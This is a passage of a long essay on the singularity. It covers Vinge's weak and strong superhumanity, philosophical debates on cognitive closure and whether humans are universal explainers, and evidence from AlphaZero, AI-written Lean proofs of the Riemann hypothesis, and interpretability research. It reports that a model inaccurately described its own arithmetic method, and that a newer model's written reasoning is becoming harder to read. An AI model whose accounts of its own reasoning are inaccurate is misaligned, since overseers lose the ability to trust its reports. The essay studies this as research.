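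Buchanan's view fits our existing beliefs about human equality better. But it is a view about what the new minds ought to do, and they might not do it. Many human philosophers have argued on behalf of animals, and their arguments have given animals little protection. A different answer to Vinge's case is that the ability to suffer is what counts. On that view, it would be wrong to use us in this way, and so is much of what people already do to animals.

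Vinge doubted that "good" and "evil" would still apply. He thought these ideas assume separate, unchanging minds joined by slow connections such as speech, and that in a world where minds merged and split, even his best case in some ways resembled his worst. He has a point about consent and blame, since it is hard to say who agreed to something, or who is at fault for it, if the individuals involved soon cease to exist. But pain would still be bad for whatever mind felt it, so not all of ethics depends on minds staying separate.

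### When would it be an existential catastrophe?

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that either brings intelligent life that began on Earth to a premature end or permanently and drastically destroys that life's potential for desirable development. The second condition can be met without anyone dying. The definition refers to intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens*, so posthumans and AIs can carry the potential forward. The table applies this definition to several possible futures.

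| Outcome | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|
| People change gradually and by choice, and lead richer lives | No |
| Machines dominate people for a century, and people then regain control with their prospects intact | No, because the harm is not permanent |
| Human-like minds survive only as components, and the larger minds have little worth valuing | Yes, if permanent |
| Unconscious machines replace everyone and spread through space | Yes, if value requires experience |
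| Humanity dies out, but conscious successors flourish for millions of years | Arguably not |
| A benevolent AI looks after people for ever, and they decide nothing important | Disputed |
| People permanently give up any technology that could make them posthuman | Possibly |

The case of the unconscious machines is an example of what Bostrom calls flawed realisation, in which a civilisation reaches its full technological power but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had. An outside observer might see cities and science on every planet and consider the civilisation a great success, although no one there would be conscious to enjoy them.

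Bostrom's definition doesn't settle whether Vinge's worst case would be a catastrophe, because it leaves open what counts as desirable. If the larger minds led wonderful lives, the potential of Earth's intelligent life might be largely fulfilled, even though minds like ours had been enslaved. But anyone who thinks that no amount of happiness in some minds can make up for slavery in others would still call it a catastrophe.

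The benevolent AI raises the same problem. A world it runs well, full of contented people, could be close to the best possible future if only welfare matters. But if governing ourselves is part of what makes a future worth having, as Amodei's remark implies, that world has permanently lost something essential. The loss would be much less serious if people could reverse the decision to let the AI govern.

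Bostrom suggests that permanently giving up posthuman technology might itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would rule out all the good lives that he thinks only posthumans could live. But if, as Agar holds, the best things in life are good for us because we are human, a species that stayed human for another million years would have missed little that it had reason to want.

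## Why would later minds be beyond our understanding?

Part of the singularity claim is that nobody alive today could comprehend the minds that come after the transition. Vinge first met this problem as a writer. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence, and the obvious sequel was a story about the first amplified human. He never wrote that sequel, but according to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, he tried something similar and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

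By 1993 Vinge thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, had met "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now put it only a short time away. Campbell was probably right about the story, because a novelist has to invent what the characters think and say. It is less clear that the wall stops someone who only wants to know roughly how things will turn out.

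### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs faster. He asks readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given years of their own time, the prisoners would surely find a way out, and each day for the masters would give them more than 2,700 years to think. People would find it very hard to keep up with such a mind, but a person could have had any one of its thoughts.

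A mind with "strong superhumanity" would differ from ours in kind. Vinge admits that he can't say precisely what it would be like, but he compares the gap to the one between dogs and humans. A dog's mind run at a million times its normal speed would live a thousand years in less than nine hours, but Vinge doubts that those years would add up to any human insight. If later minds are as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, extra time and effort won't help us catch up. Vinge thinks that too much speculation about superintelligence assumes the weak kind, and that the strong kind is a better guide to life after the singularity.

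### Four ways of not understanding

When people call a mind incomprehensible, they may mean any of four things:

1. We can't predict what it will do.
2. We can't follow its reasoning.
3. We can't grasp its concepts.
4. We can't know what its experience is like.

The table gives ordinary or imaginable cases in which some of these fail and others don't.

| Case | Predict its actions? | Follow its reasoning? | Grasp its concepts? | Know its experience? |
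|---|---|---|---|---|
| A club player watches a grandmaster, who explains the moves afterwards | No | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| A human mind running a million times faster adds up a trillion figures | Yes, with an ordinary computer | No, there are too many steps | Yes | Roughly |
| A three-year-old watches her father do his accounts every Sunday | Yes | No | No | Partly, since she knows boredom |
| A zoologist studies a bat hunting moths by sonar | Mostly | Yes, as far as it reasons | Yes | No |

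None of these failures guarantees all the others. Someone who lacks a concept can't properly follow reasoning that depends on it, but can still make good predictions. The three-year-old doesn't understand what her father does on Sundays, but she can predict where he will be.

### The stronger player

Chess shows that we can predict what a better mind will achieve without being able to predict its actions. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and for either man he would guess the move that looks best to him. He still expects Kasparov to win, so his belief that Kasparov is the better player is a belief about how the game will end.

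Arbital, an online reference work on AI, makes the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your odds. Your predictions for any single move are the same for both programs, but you expect very different games. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and your chances of winning have fallen, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

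So we can know something about minds smarter than our own, but this kind of prediction requires knowing their goal, which is obvious in chess. As a reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* points out, you have to know that Kasparov is trying to win. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, extends the argument from chess programs to AI in general by arguing that the smarter the system, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help much if we don't know the goal, because we still can't predict whether any people will be left once the system reaches it.

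Arbital argues that we can have some idea of a very capable mind's methods even if we don't know its purposes. We might expect it to gather energy and materials, because these are useful for almost any goal. Similarly, explorers who found a huge alien machine might recognise cables that carry power efficiently without knowing what the power was for.

Exact prediction is also possible without understanding. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the programmers of a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". With machine aid, anyone could predict Deep Blue's next move by running a second copy of the program, without learning why the move was good. This method is less useful for superhuman minds in general, because running a copy means creating another such mind.

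### Concepts we could never form

Vinge's dog suggests a deeper failure, in which a mind lacks the concepts it would need. Philosophers call this cognitive closure. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if that mind can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, and humans may be able to grasp things that monkeys can't. Electrons are real even though monkeys presumably can't form the concept of one.

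McGinn illustrates cognitive closure with a "Humean mind", named after the philosopher David Hume, in which every idea is a copy of something perceived. Such a mind could see water freeze and wonder why, but it could never find the answer, because the answer involves molecules too small to perceive. The world would always seem mysterious to it, even though nothing in the world was. McGinn believes we are in the same position when we ask how the brain produces consciousness. He argues that human minds, like other biological products, must have some limits.

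Human understanding could have such limits, but it is hard to say where they are. McGinn accepts that centuries of failure on a problem are suggestive and not conclusive. His own historical example gives a reason for caution: the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and he seems to have been wrong. McGinn also says that we might be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but some five-year-olds grow up to understand it, so the comparison doesn't show that our limits are permanent.

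Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses being unable to produce the true theory of something with being unable to grasp that theory intuitively once we have it. People can fully grasp a false theory, such as Ptolemy's model of the planets circling the Earth, and they can have a true theory that never makes intuitive sense to them. Quantum mechanics may be an example of the second case, since physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions but still disagree about what it means. McGinn's evidence is mostly about bewilderment, so at best it shows that we lack the intuitive grasp.

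This distinction suggests a milder future than the one in Vinge's dog example. A dog can't test a theory of electrons or use it to build things, but people might be able to do both with a theory from a later mind, even if none of them ever felt they understood why it was true.

Vlerick and Boudry also say that closure has to hold in principle, so failing to understand something for lack of time doesn't count. For people living alongside a much faster mind, though, lack of time could have nearly the same effect. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for sixty years would read about 2.6 billion words. A mind that wrote out its reasoning a million times faster than that person reads would produce as much in under eleven minutes. Even if every sentence were clear, the reader would still have to rely on a summary.

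Memory is a further limit. People can hold only about four separate items in mind at once, and they handle anything bigger by grouping several parts into one idea, as a chess player sees a castled king and its pawns as a single unit. This works well for most of science, but it might not work for a theory with a thousand parts that all had to be considered together.

### Knowing what it is like

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that a bat must experience something when it finds its way by echoes, but that we can't know from our own point of view what that experience is like. McGinn gives the parallel case of a man born blind, who can't grasp what it is like to see red. A review of Roden's book *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares posthumans' experience to that of Nagel's bat.

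Posthuman experience could be much stranger than a bat's. Roden cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who thinks our sense of being a self depends on having all our senses and limbs in one body. A swarm intelligence made up of many moving units might have experiences that didn't belong to any "I".

Of the four failures, this one is the most likely and the most familiar. A sighted woman and her blind husband can't fully share each other's experience, but they can run a household together and usually know what the other will do. Similarly, even if we didn't know what posthuman life feels like, we might still understand posthumans well enough to live alongside them. But not knowing would be a serious problem for anyone trying to decide whether such a life was worth having.

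### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks humans can understand anything that can be explained. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the main passage from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in which he replies to the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if our brains are only too slow or too small, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If something else would stop us from understanding, then Rees is in effect claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

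In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that the brain is a universal computer, one that can run any program that any other computer can run. In his view, only speed and memory therefore limit the brain, and technology can add to both. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than we do, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

Universality is a claim about what is possible in principle. Deutsch writes in an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website that a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical object "provided it is given enough time and memory". The time and memory needed can be enormous. A person who checked one route a second would need about 39 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe, to compare every round trip through 21 cities. A laptop with a good method can find the shortest trip in seconds,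 which supports Deutsch's point about tools. But he also told Patel that nobody could solve some larger versions of this problem in the age of the universe.

It is also doubtful that people understand everything their tools work out. One contributor to the forum discussion says that a notebook helped Einstein because the important results came back into his head, where he could reason further with them. A person who followed step-by-step instructions for simulating a vast mind might carry out every step correctly without understanding any of the mind's thoughts.

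Deutsch also told Patel he guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. If so, apes already have nearly all the hardware they need to understand quantum theory, and what they lack is the right program. The real disagreement is over whether another program could surpass ours in the way ours surpasses the ape's. Deutsch thinks not, because he believes the ability to explain things came to humans in one jump and has no higher level. In his book, however, he only guesses that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer like us, and allows that other levels are conceivable. The universality of hardware can't settle this, since by his own account it also holds for minds that explain nothing.

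Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism also seems too strong. Nothing supernatural stops monkeys from understanding electrons, and the way our brains work could limit us similarly. He can answer that monkeys don't produce explanations at all, so we can't infer from them the limits of a creature that does.

More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and struggle with tasks such as adding up a deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, the obstacle is what people have learned and want to learn, much as an adult could learn Mandarin but never does. Even if he is right, a universal ability to understand may be of little use in practice, because someone who would need forty years of study to understand a new kind of mind will never understand it if she never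 begins.

### Would the step from dog to human repeat?

Vinge's analogy assumes that whatever separates people from dogs could separate later minds from people. People differ from dogs largely in having language and theory. Deutsch told Patel that a wolf chasing a rabbit through unfamiliar trees does something more complicated than a person telling a story about a wolf by a campfire. But without language the wolf can't tell the story, describe what isn't there, pass on an explanation or learn that an explanation was wrong. On Donald Davidson's view, as Roden explains it, dogs have no beliefs at all, because a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that beliefs can be mistaken, which he thought required language.

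A species with language and theory can discuss anything it can describe, including its own ignorance. A person who doesn't understand relativity can ask what it is about, learn part of it and find out which part she is missing, while a dog can't even be puzzled by it. If this is the main difference between dogs and humans, the step from one to the other consisted of gaining a general means of explanation, which may happen only once.

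History also counts against the analogy. Human brains have hardly changed in the past thousand years, but people have developed concepts such as the gene, the electron and the computer program, which nobody in the year 1000 could have explained, while dogs have achieved nothing comparable. So human minds reach new kinds of insight when they get more time, which Vinge says a dog's mind would not do. However, these concepts were the work of many people with books and instruments, not of one mind running for longer. They show that human understanding can grow a great deal, though not that it can grow for ever.

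Vinge's defenders can reply that nobody could have predicted language from the behaviour of animals without it. There may be something as far beyond language as language is beyond barking, and we would be unable to describe it. The merging minds Vinge expected might have it, and so might Roden's beings who no longer think in sentences. But we know of only one step that large, the one from dog to human, and one case is a weak basis for expecting another.

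### Could a way of thinking be wholly untranslatable?

Davidson also argued against the possibility of minds whose concepts are completely closed to us. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) considers whether some beings might organise the world through concepts so unlike ours that we could translate none of their language, and asks what could show that they had a language at all. To interpret a stranger's sounds, we have to work out what she means and what she believes at the same time, and we can do this only by assuming that she is right about most ordinary things. If she says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, we guess that the word has to do with rabbits because we assume that she has seen one. If no such guess ever worked, we would have no reason to call the sounds speech. We can make sense of some disagreements and gaps when most of our guesses work, but only against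 a background that both sides share.

Davidson's argument is strong against total incomprehension but much weaker against partial incomprehension. Nagel replied in 1986 by imagining a world in which everyone has a permanent mental age of nine. Its people could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude that no thought was beyond them, but general relativity would be. An ordinary adult who arrived there could understand everything they said, while they could follow her on rabbits or the weather but not on physics. A later mind could likewise understand us completely and share many everyday beliefs with us, even if much of what it cared about could not be translated into our language.

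A mind could also reveal its intelligence through what it makes. The explorers in Arbital's example recognise the alien machine as the work of a clever mind without hearing a word from its builders. Davidson might answer that the explorers are already interpreting the builders, because they assume the builders wanted to move power efficiently. But that is very little to understand about a mind, and the explorers could still be unable to understand the rest of what the builders think.

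In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) imagines a "hyperplastic" agent that could make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure. If mental states depend on physical ones but nobody can work out either from the other, such an agent could never tell what a change to itself would make it believe or want, so the ideas of belief and desire would be useless to it. We understand one another largely through those ideas, and if we couldn't apply them to the agent, we might not recognise it as one. Roden says that a hyperplastic agent is an ideal limit and may be impossible in a world like ours. A real agent would also have some reason to avoid becoming hyperplastic, because it couldn't carry out a long plan if it couldn't tell what it would want tomorrow.

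### Finding out by making them

Roden doesn't think posthumans must be beyond our understanding. In his earlier paper, he argues that if humans were in principle unable to understand some being, that inability would be part of a human essence. Since he rejects such essences, he concludes that there is no fixed set of things humans can't understand. But humans can share a limit without having an essence. Our present bodies prevent us from holding our breath for a day, and our present brains could limit our understanding in the same way. Roden allows for something like this when he grants that posthuman thinking might be incomprehensible to anyone who had not been altered to the same degree.

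More importantly, he expects the characteristics of posthumans to be "diachronically emergent", which means that nobody can work them out from the starting conditions and people can discover them only by letting the process run. In the nineteenth century George Boole and Gottlob Frege developed formal systems of logic that later underlay programming languages. Nobody at the time could have foreseen what would come of such an abstract subject. But once such a thing has happened, people can study it, as students now study computing, and predict similar cases. On this view, we could come to understand posthumans once they exist, even though we cannot foresee what they will be like.

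Roden therefore thinks we can get substantial knowledge of posthuman lives only by witnessing posthumans, making them or becoming them. He concludes in the earlier paper that we have an interest in making or becoming posthumans, since otherwise we can't judge what our technology is leading to. By 2018 he was calling this an impasse, because people would have to decide whether to make or become posthumans before they could know enough to decide well.

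Roden is probably right about the details of posthuman life, but his conclusion that we should go ahead and create it is much weaker. Wanting to know whether something is dangerous is a poor reason to create it, especially if the result might be impossible to undo. People could instead build limited systems first and study those. The difficulty, which the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article draws from Roden's book, is that we might not notice the transition to posthuman life until it had already happened.

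### Incomprehensible to whom?

In Kurzweil's version of the singularity, people merge with the new minds, which makes it harder to say that those minds will be beyond our understanding. Some of them would be people who were once like us, and they should be able to think the new thoughts. People often claim both that we will merge with these minds and that they will be beyond us. Both can be true only if "we" means the people who merge and "us" means people as they are now. Unaltered people would then be unable to understand altered ones, much as a child can't understand the work she will do as a physicist.

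*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* considers a person who slowly extends his brain with better hardware, which becomes part of his mind. His later self might come to understand anything, but couldn't explain it to his earlier self, just as an adult couldn't explain the uses of group theory in semiconductor physics to himself at kindergarten age. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols, but he would have no idea why he was doing it.

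Merging wouldn't give people every kind of understanding either. Someone who became a posthuman would know what the experience was like and could use the new concepts, but she might still be unable to explain how her own mind worked. We already have human minds, and McGinn thinks we may never understand how they arise from our brains. Roden adds that having an experience doesn't always tell us much about its structure. For instance, people can see differences between shades of colour that are too fine to remember or describe a moment later. A merged mind would probably have both more structure than ours and more ability to understand it.

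People who stayed unaltered might get help from those who were only partly altered. Roden suggests that the technology that makes posthumans might also produce go-betweens who could think in both ways. In his 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge imagined "applied theologians" who study godlike minds from a safe distance. With enough go-betweens, each close enough to the next to hold a conversation, some account of what the most advanced minds were doing could reach ordinary people. It would be simplified, roughly as a popular article simplifies a physics paper. Unaltered people would have to trust the go-betweens, though, because they might never be able to check the original, as a reader of popular physics can after enough years of study.

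## Can people understand what AI systems produce now?

Nobody can examine a posthuman mind yet, but AI systems already play chess better than any person and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. If people can learn what these systems have found, later minds may be less opaque than Vinge expected; otherwise, the gap in understanding he predicted may already be opening.

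The evidence gives only limited support to either side. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably share more of our concepts than a mind built some other way would. Chess and mathematics have very clear standards of success, which most subjects lack. Today's systems also don't seem to be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, so understanding them wouldn't show that we could understand a mind that far beyond us.

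### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero avoids the first of these problems, because it learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched it for ideas that human players didn't have and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and a search procedure uses the network to look several moves ahead. The study had four steps:

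1. **Find a candidate.** The team compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for a weighted combination of the network's numbers that was consistently higher along the chosen lines, and treated it as a possible concept.
2. **Test whether it can be taught.** They trained a weaker version of the network on positions that showed the concept, and kept the concept if the weaker version then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions.
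3. **Test whether it is new.** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games captured it better than patterns from human games did.
4. **Teach it to people.** The grandmasters tried to find the best move in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions that showed the same concepts.

All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may know things about chess that people don't, but that people can learn them.

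Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. The second step matters more for the singularity claim because it removed any concept that the weaker network couldn't learn. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's new concepts, but it doesn't show how many others they can't learn.

The grandmasters also learned from examples, without a definition in words. A player might get better at finding such moves and still be unable to say what they have in common.

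### How a proof can be certain before anyone understands it

In mathematics, people can now be sure that an AI system's answer is right without knowing why. They use a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments written as computer code. Lean is the most widely used one in this work.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, you can write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and point out that their sum is 2(*m* + *n*). In Lean, you would also have to define "even" and justify each step in code. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier results and a few basic axioms, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

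The kernel could also have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. A mistake in the statement is harder to catch. If someone defined "even" wrongly, Lean would accept a correct proof about the wrong numbers, so people still have to check that the statement means what they intend.

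Checking an answer can teach you very little about it. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying, but the multiplication doesn't show how he found the factors. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that people could once check a proof only by following its reasoning, so those who were convinced usually also saw the explanation.

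People had begun to confirm proofs without fully understanding them before AI systems wrote proofs. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the German mathematician Peter Scholze asked users of Lean, a program that checks proofs, to check one of his in 2020 because nobody else knew the subject well enough. They confirmed it half a year later. But Scholze had written the proof himself, so at least one person could explain it.

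### The proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. McBurnett (2026) says in *After the heroes* that he downloaded all the Lean proofs and checked that they were internally consistent, but that he didn't understand any of them.

OpenAI also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis that day. The full Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below a given number. For a million, the estimate is about 130 higher than the true count of 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis sets a tight limit on this error for any given number, and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis sets a looser one.

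Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had made sense of the quasi-Riemann proof less than two weeks after it appeared. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says the proof uses many things that people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

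On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean program, but no ordinary paper. The program has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

The blogger thezvi quotes much of the note in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says that he chose the approach, which descends from an argument the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He singles out Claude's suggestion, used in the proof, to study the primes up to a number *X* by joining about √*X* theta lifts in a chain, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Specialists already knew how to construct theta lifts. In a footnote, Alpöge admits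 that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

### What outside checkers confirmed

Volunteers checked the program within a day. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, that the program compiled without errors and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false result, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

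Human mathematicians wrote the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, well before Claude's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how they wrote it. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and doesn't assume the hypothesis.

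This is a stricter check than most published mathematics gets, because human referees don't go through every logical step. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not yet decided whether to pay, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's president says the prize rules predate AI.

### What mathematicians could follow

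Mathematicians were much less satisfied with the explanation. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University asks himself whether he understands the proof and answers "Not yet". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* includes harsher reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about why things are true and that the program doesn't explain this at all. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have prepared a readable account before announcing anything.

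The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about the wave of results, and doesn't seem to have described trying to follow this proof. Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH*T* (2026) quotes him as saying that old questions are now getting "straight-up answered, rather than slowly illuminated with a drip-drip-drip of clues". He gives the example of a theorem about quantum computing that Yupan Liu proved with AI help. He says it would have been one of the best results in its field in 2025, but he had to remind himself that it had happened.

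The clues Aaronson mentions were often valuable in themselves. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians who struggled with old conjectures came up with new ones and developed a sense of which methods were promising. People who get the answer first have to build that understanding afterwards, and may have less reason to try.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and deny that the program is a proof, because they think a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. They have a good case that mathematicians want more than certainty, but the word "proof" matters less than what people can do with the result. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them whether or not anyone understands Claude's argument.

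### Does a shorter proof mean the difficulty is temporary?

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions of the proof. The table shows how long each would take to read at one line a minute, eight hours a day, every day, based on line counts from IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

| Version | Lines of code | With comments and blank lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
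| Original | About 15 million | 17.4 million | 99 years |
| Written for readability | About 300,000 | 477,000 | 2.7 years |
| Written to be short | About 76,000 | 113,000 | 8 months |

Many reports compare 17.4 million lines with 76,000, but only the first figure includes comments and blank lines. When both are counted the same way, the reduction is still more than 99 per cent.

Outsiders had tried to shorten the original by deleting code that the final result didn't use. They could remove only about 8 per cent, and their version never compiled. Sernau replaced each definition with what it stood for, which turned the many files into one long argument. He could then simplify steps that had been in different files and repackage the result. Some parts also needed entirely new arguments.

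The original was so long partly because Claude had to build a lot of background first. The outsiders found that the final argument made up only 6.6 per cent of the program. Much of the rest was established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean. In an ordinary paper, a mathematician would cite a textbook for it.

Alpöge added to the confusion by claiming that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later called this a joke and apologised. The way the proof was first presented was therefore a poor guide to how hard its ideas are.

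People's first proofs are also often far longer than necessary. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to almost prove that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, thinks the field should give more credit for finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

But a short program isn't an explanation. One checker accepted the original in just over three minutes without understanding the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote all the code and the accompanying guide for the new versions, and no mathematician had read either version through when Sernau released them. The shortest may be harder to follow than the longer one, because its writers cared only about length.

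Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been turning the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis into ordinary mathematics with help from Claude and two other AI systems. His draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects mathematicians working together could produce a readable version in under 10,000 pages, perhaps under 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. By comparison, the proof classifying the finite simple groups, which people wrote over several decades, is well over 10,000 pages long.

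Experts will therefore probably understand this proof in time. A good test would be whether they can use its ideas to prove something new without asking an AI system. Even if they can, the wider problem could remain, because AI systems might produce results faster than people can understand them. A team that spent two weeks on each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need almost 28 years. Many teams could share the work, but the next release might be larger.

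Mathematicians can also check an AI system's explanations in a way that most people who rely on AI can't. If Claude explains a step in the proof, they can write the explanation in Lean and find out whether it works. A doctor who asks an AI system why it recommends a treatment has no equivalent check, so a clear but wrong explanation might convince her that she understands the recommendation when she doesn't.

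### Looking inside the systems

Even someone who followed every line of the Riemann proof wouldn't know how Claude came up with it. Claude is a neural network, which consists of many simple units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Training sets the strength of the connections between them, so no engineer has chosen what any neuron does. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the neurons do.

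The main difficulty in interpreting AI models has been that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as a programming term and a type of food. Researchers have therefore trained separate networks to split the activity into "features" that are easier to name. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, used this approach to trace how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the sum and another computed its last digit, 5, which together gave 95.

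When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the model had used a different one, which the team could understand only by looking inside the model. They got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and adding two numbers is far simpler than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

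In October 2026, researchers claimed that single neurons were easier to interpret than people had thought. According to thezvi, they found that most neurons have one meaning that a person can interpret, and that labeling them one by one is practical. He thought the first reactions greatly exaggerated the result, but called it excellent news that should make the remaining work easier.

If the claim holds up, researchers will have something like a dictionary for a neural network. That wouldn't be enough to explain how Claude arrived at a chain of √*X* theta lifts, because they would also need to know how a vast number of neurons worked together over a long stretch of reasoning. Researchers with the full wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain face a similar problem.

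Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people another way to follow them. OpenAI has reported that its newest model's written reasoning is harder to read than that of earlier models. Even clear reasoning may leave out what produced the answer, as the addition example suggests, but people lose a useful source of evidence if they can no longer read it.

### Which kind of understanding is failing?

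Most of this evidence concerns whether people can follow an AI system's reasoning, which is one of the four ways a mind might be incomprehensible. So far, people often can't follow it at first, but in the quasi-Riemann case experts could follow it within weeks.

There is less evidence about whether people can grasp AI systems' concepts, but it looks encouraging. Grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's concepts, and Alpöge could describe Claude's key step in terms that specialists already use. Nobody has yet found a clear example of an AI system's concept that human experts can't form. We should be careful about concluding that none exist, because such a concept would be hard to recognise. It might look like a pointless detour in a proof or a neuron that nobody can label.

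These studies provide little evidence about whether people can predict what AI systems will do. Knowing how a model adds two numbers isn't enough to predict how it will behave when running a company. The studies provide no evidence about whether AI systems have experiences or what those experiences are like.

The AI work mathematicians have seen so far mostly resembles Vinge's weak superhumanity, in which a mind reasons faster than we can but uses ideas we could learn. The Riemann proof might still contain something stranger. Keating's first impression was that it works quite differently from the quasi-Riemann proof, whose ideas he found largely familiar. If mathematicians spent years on the shorter versions and could confirm every step but never say what the main idea was, that would be the best evidence yet for strong superhumanity.

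## Could the change be stopped or undone?

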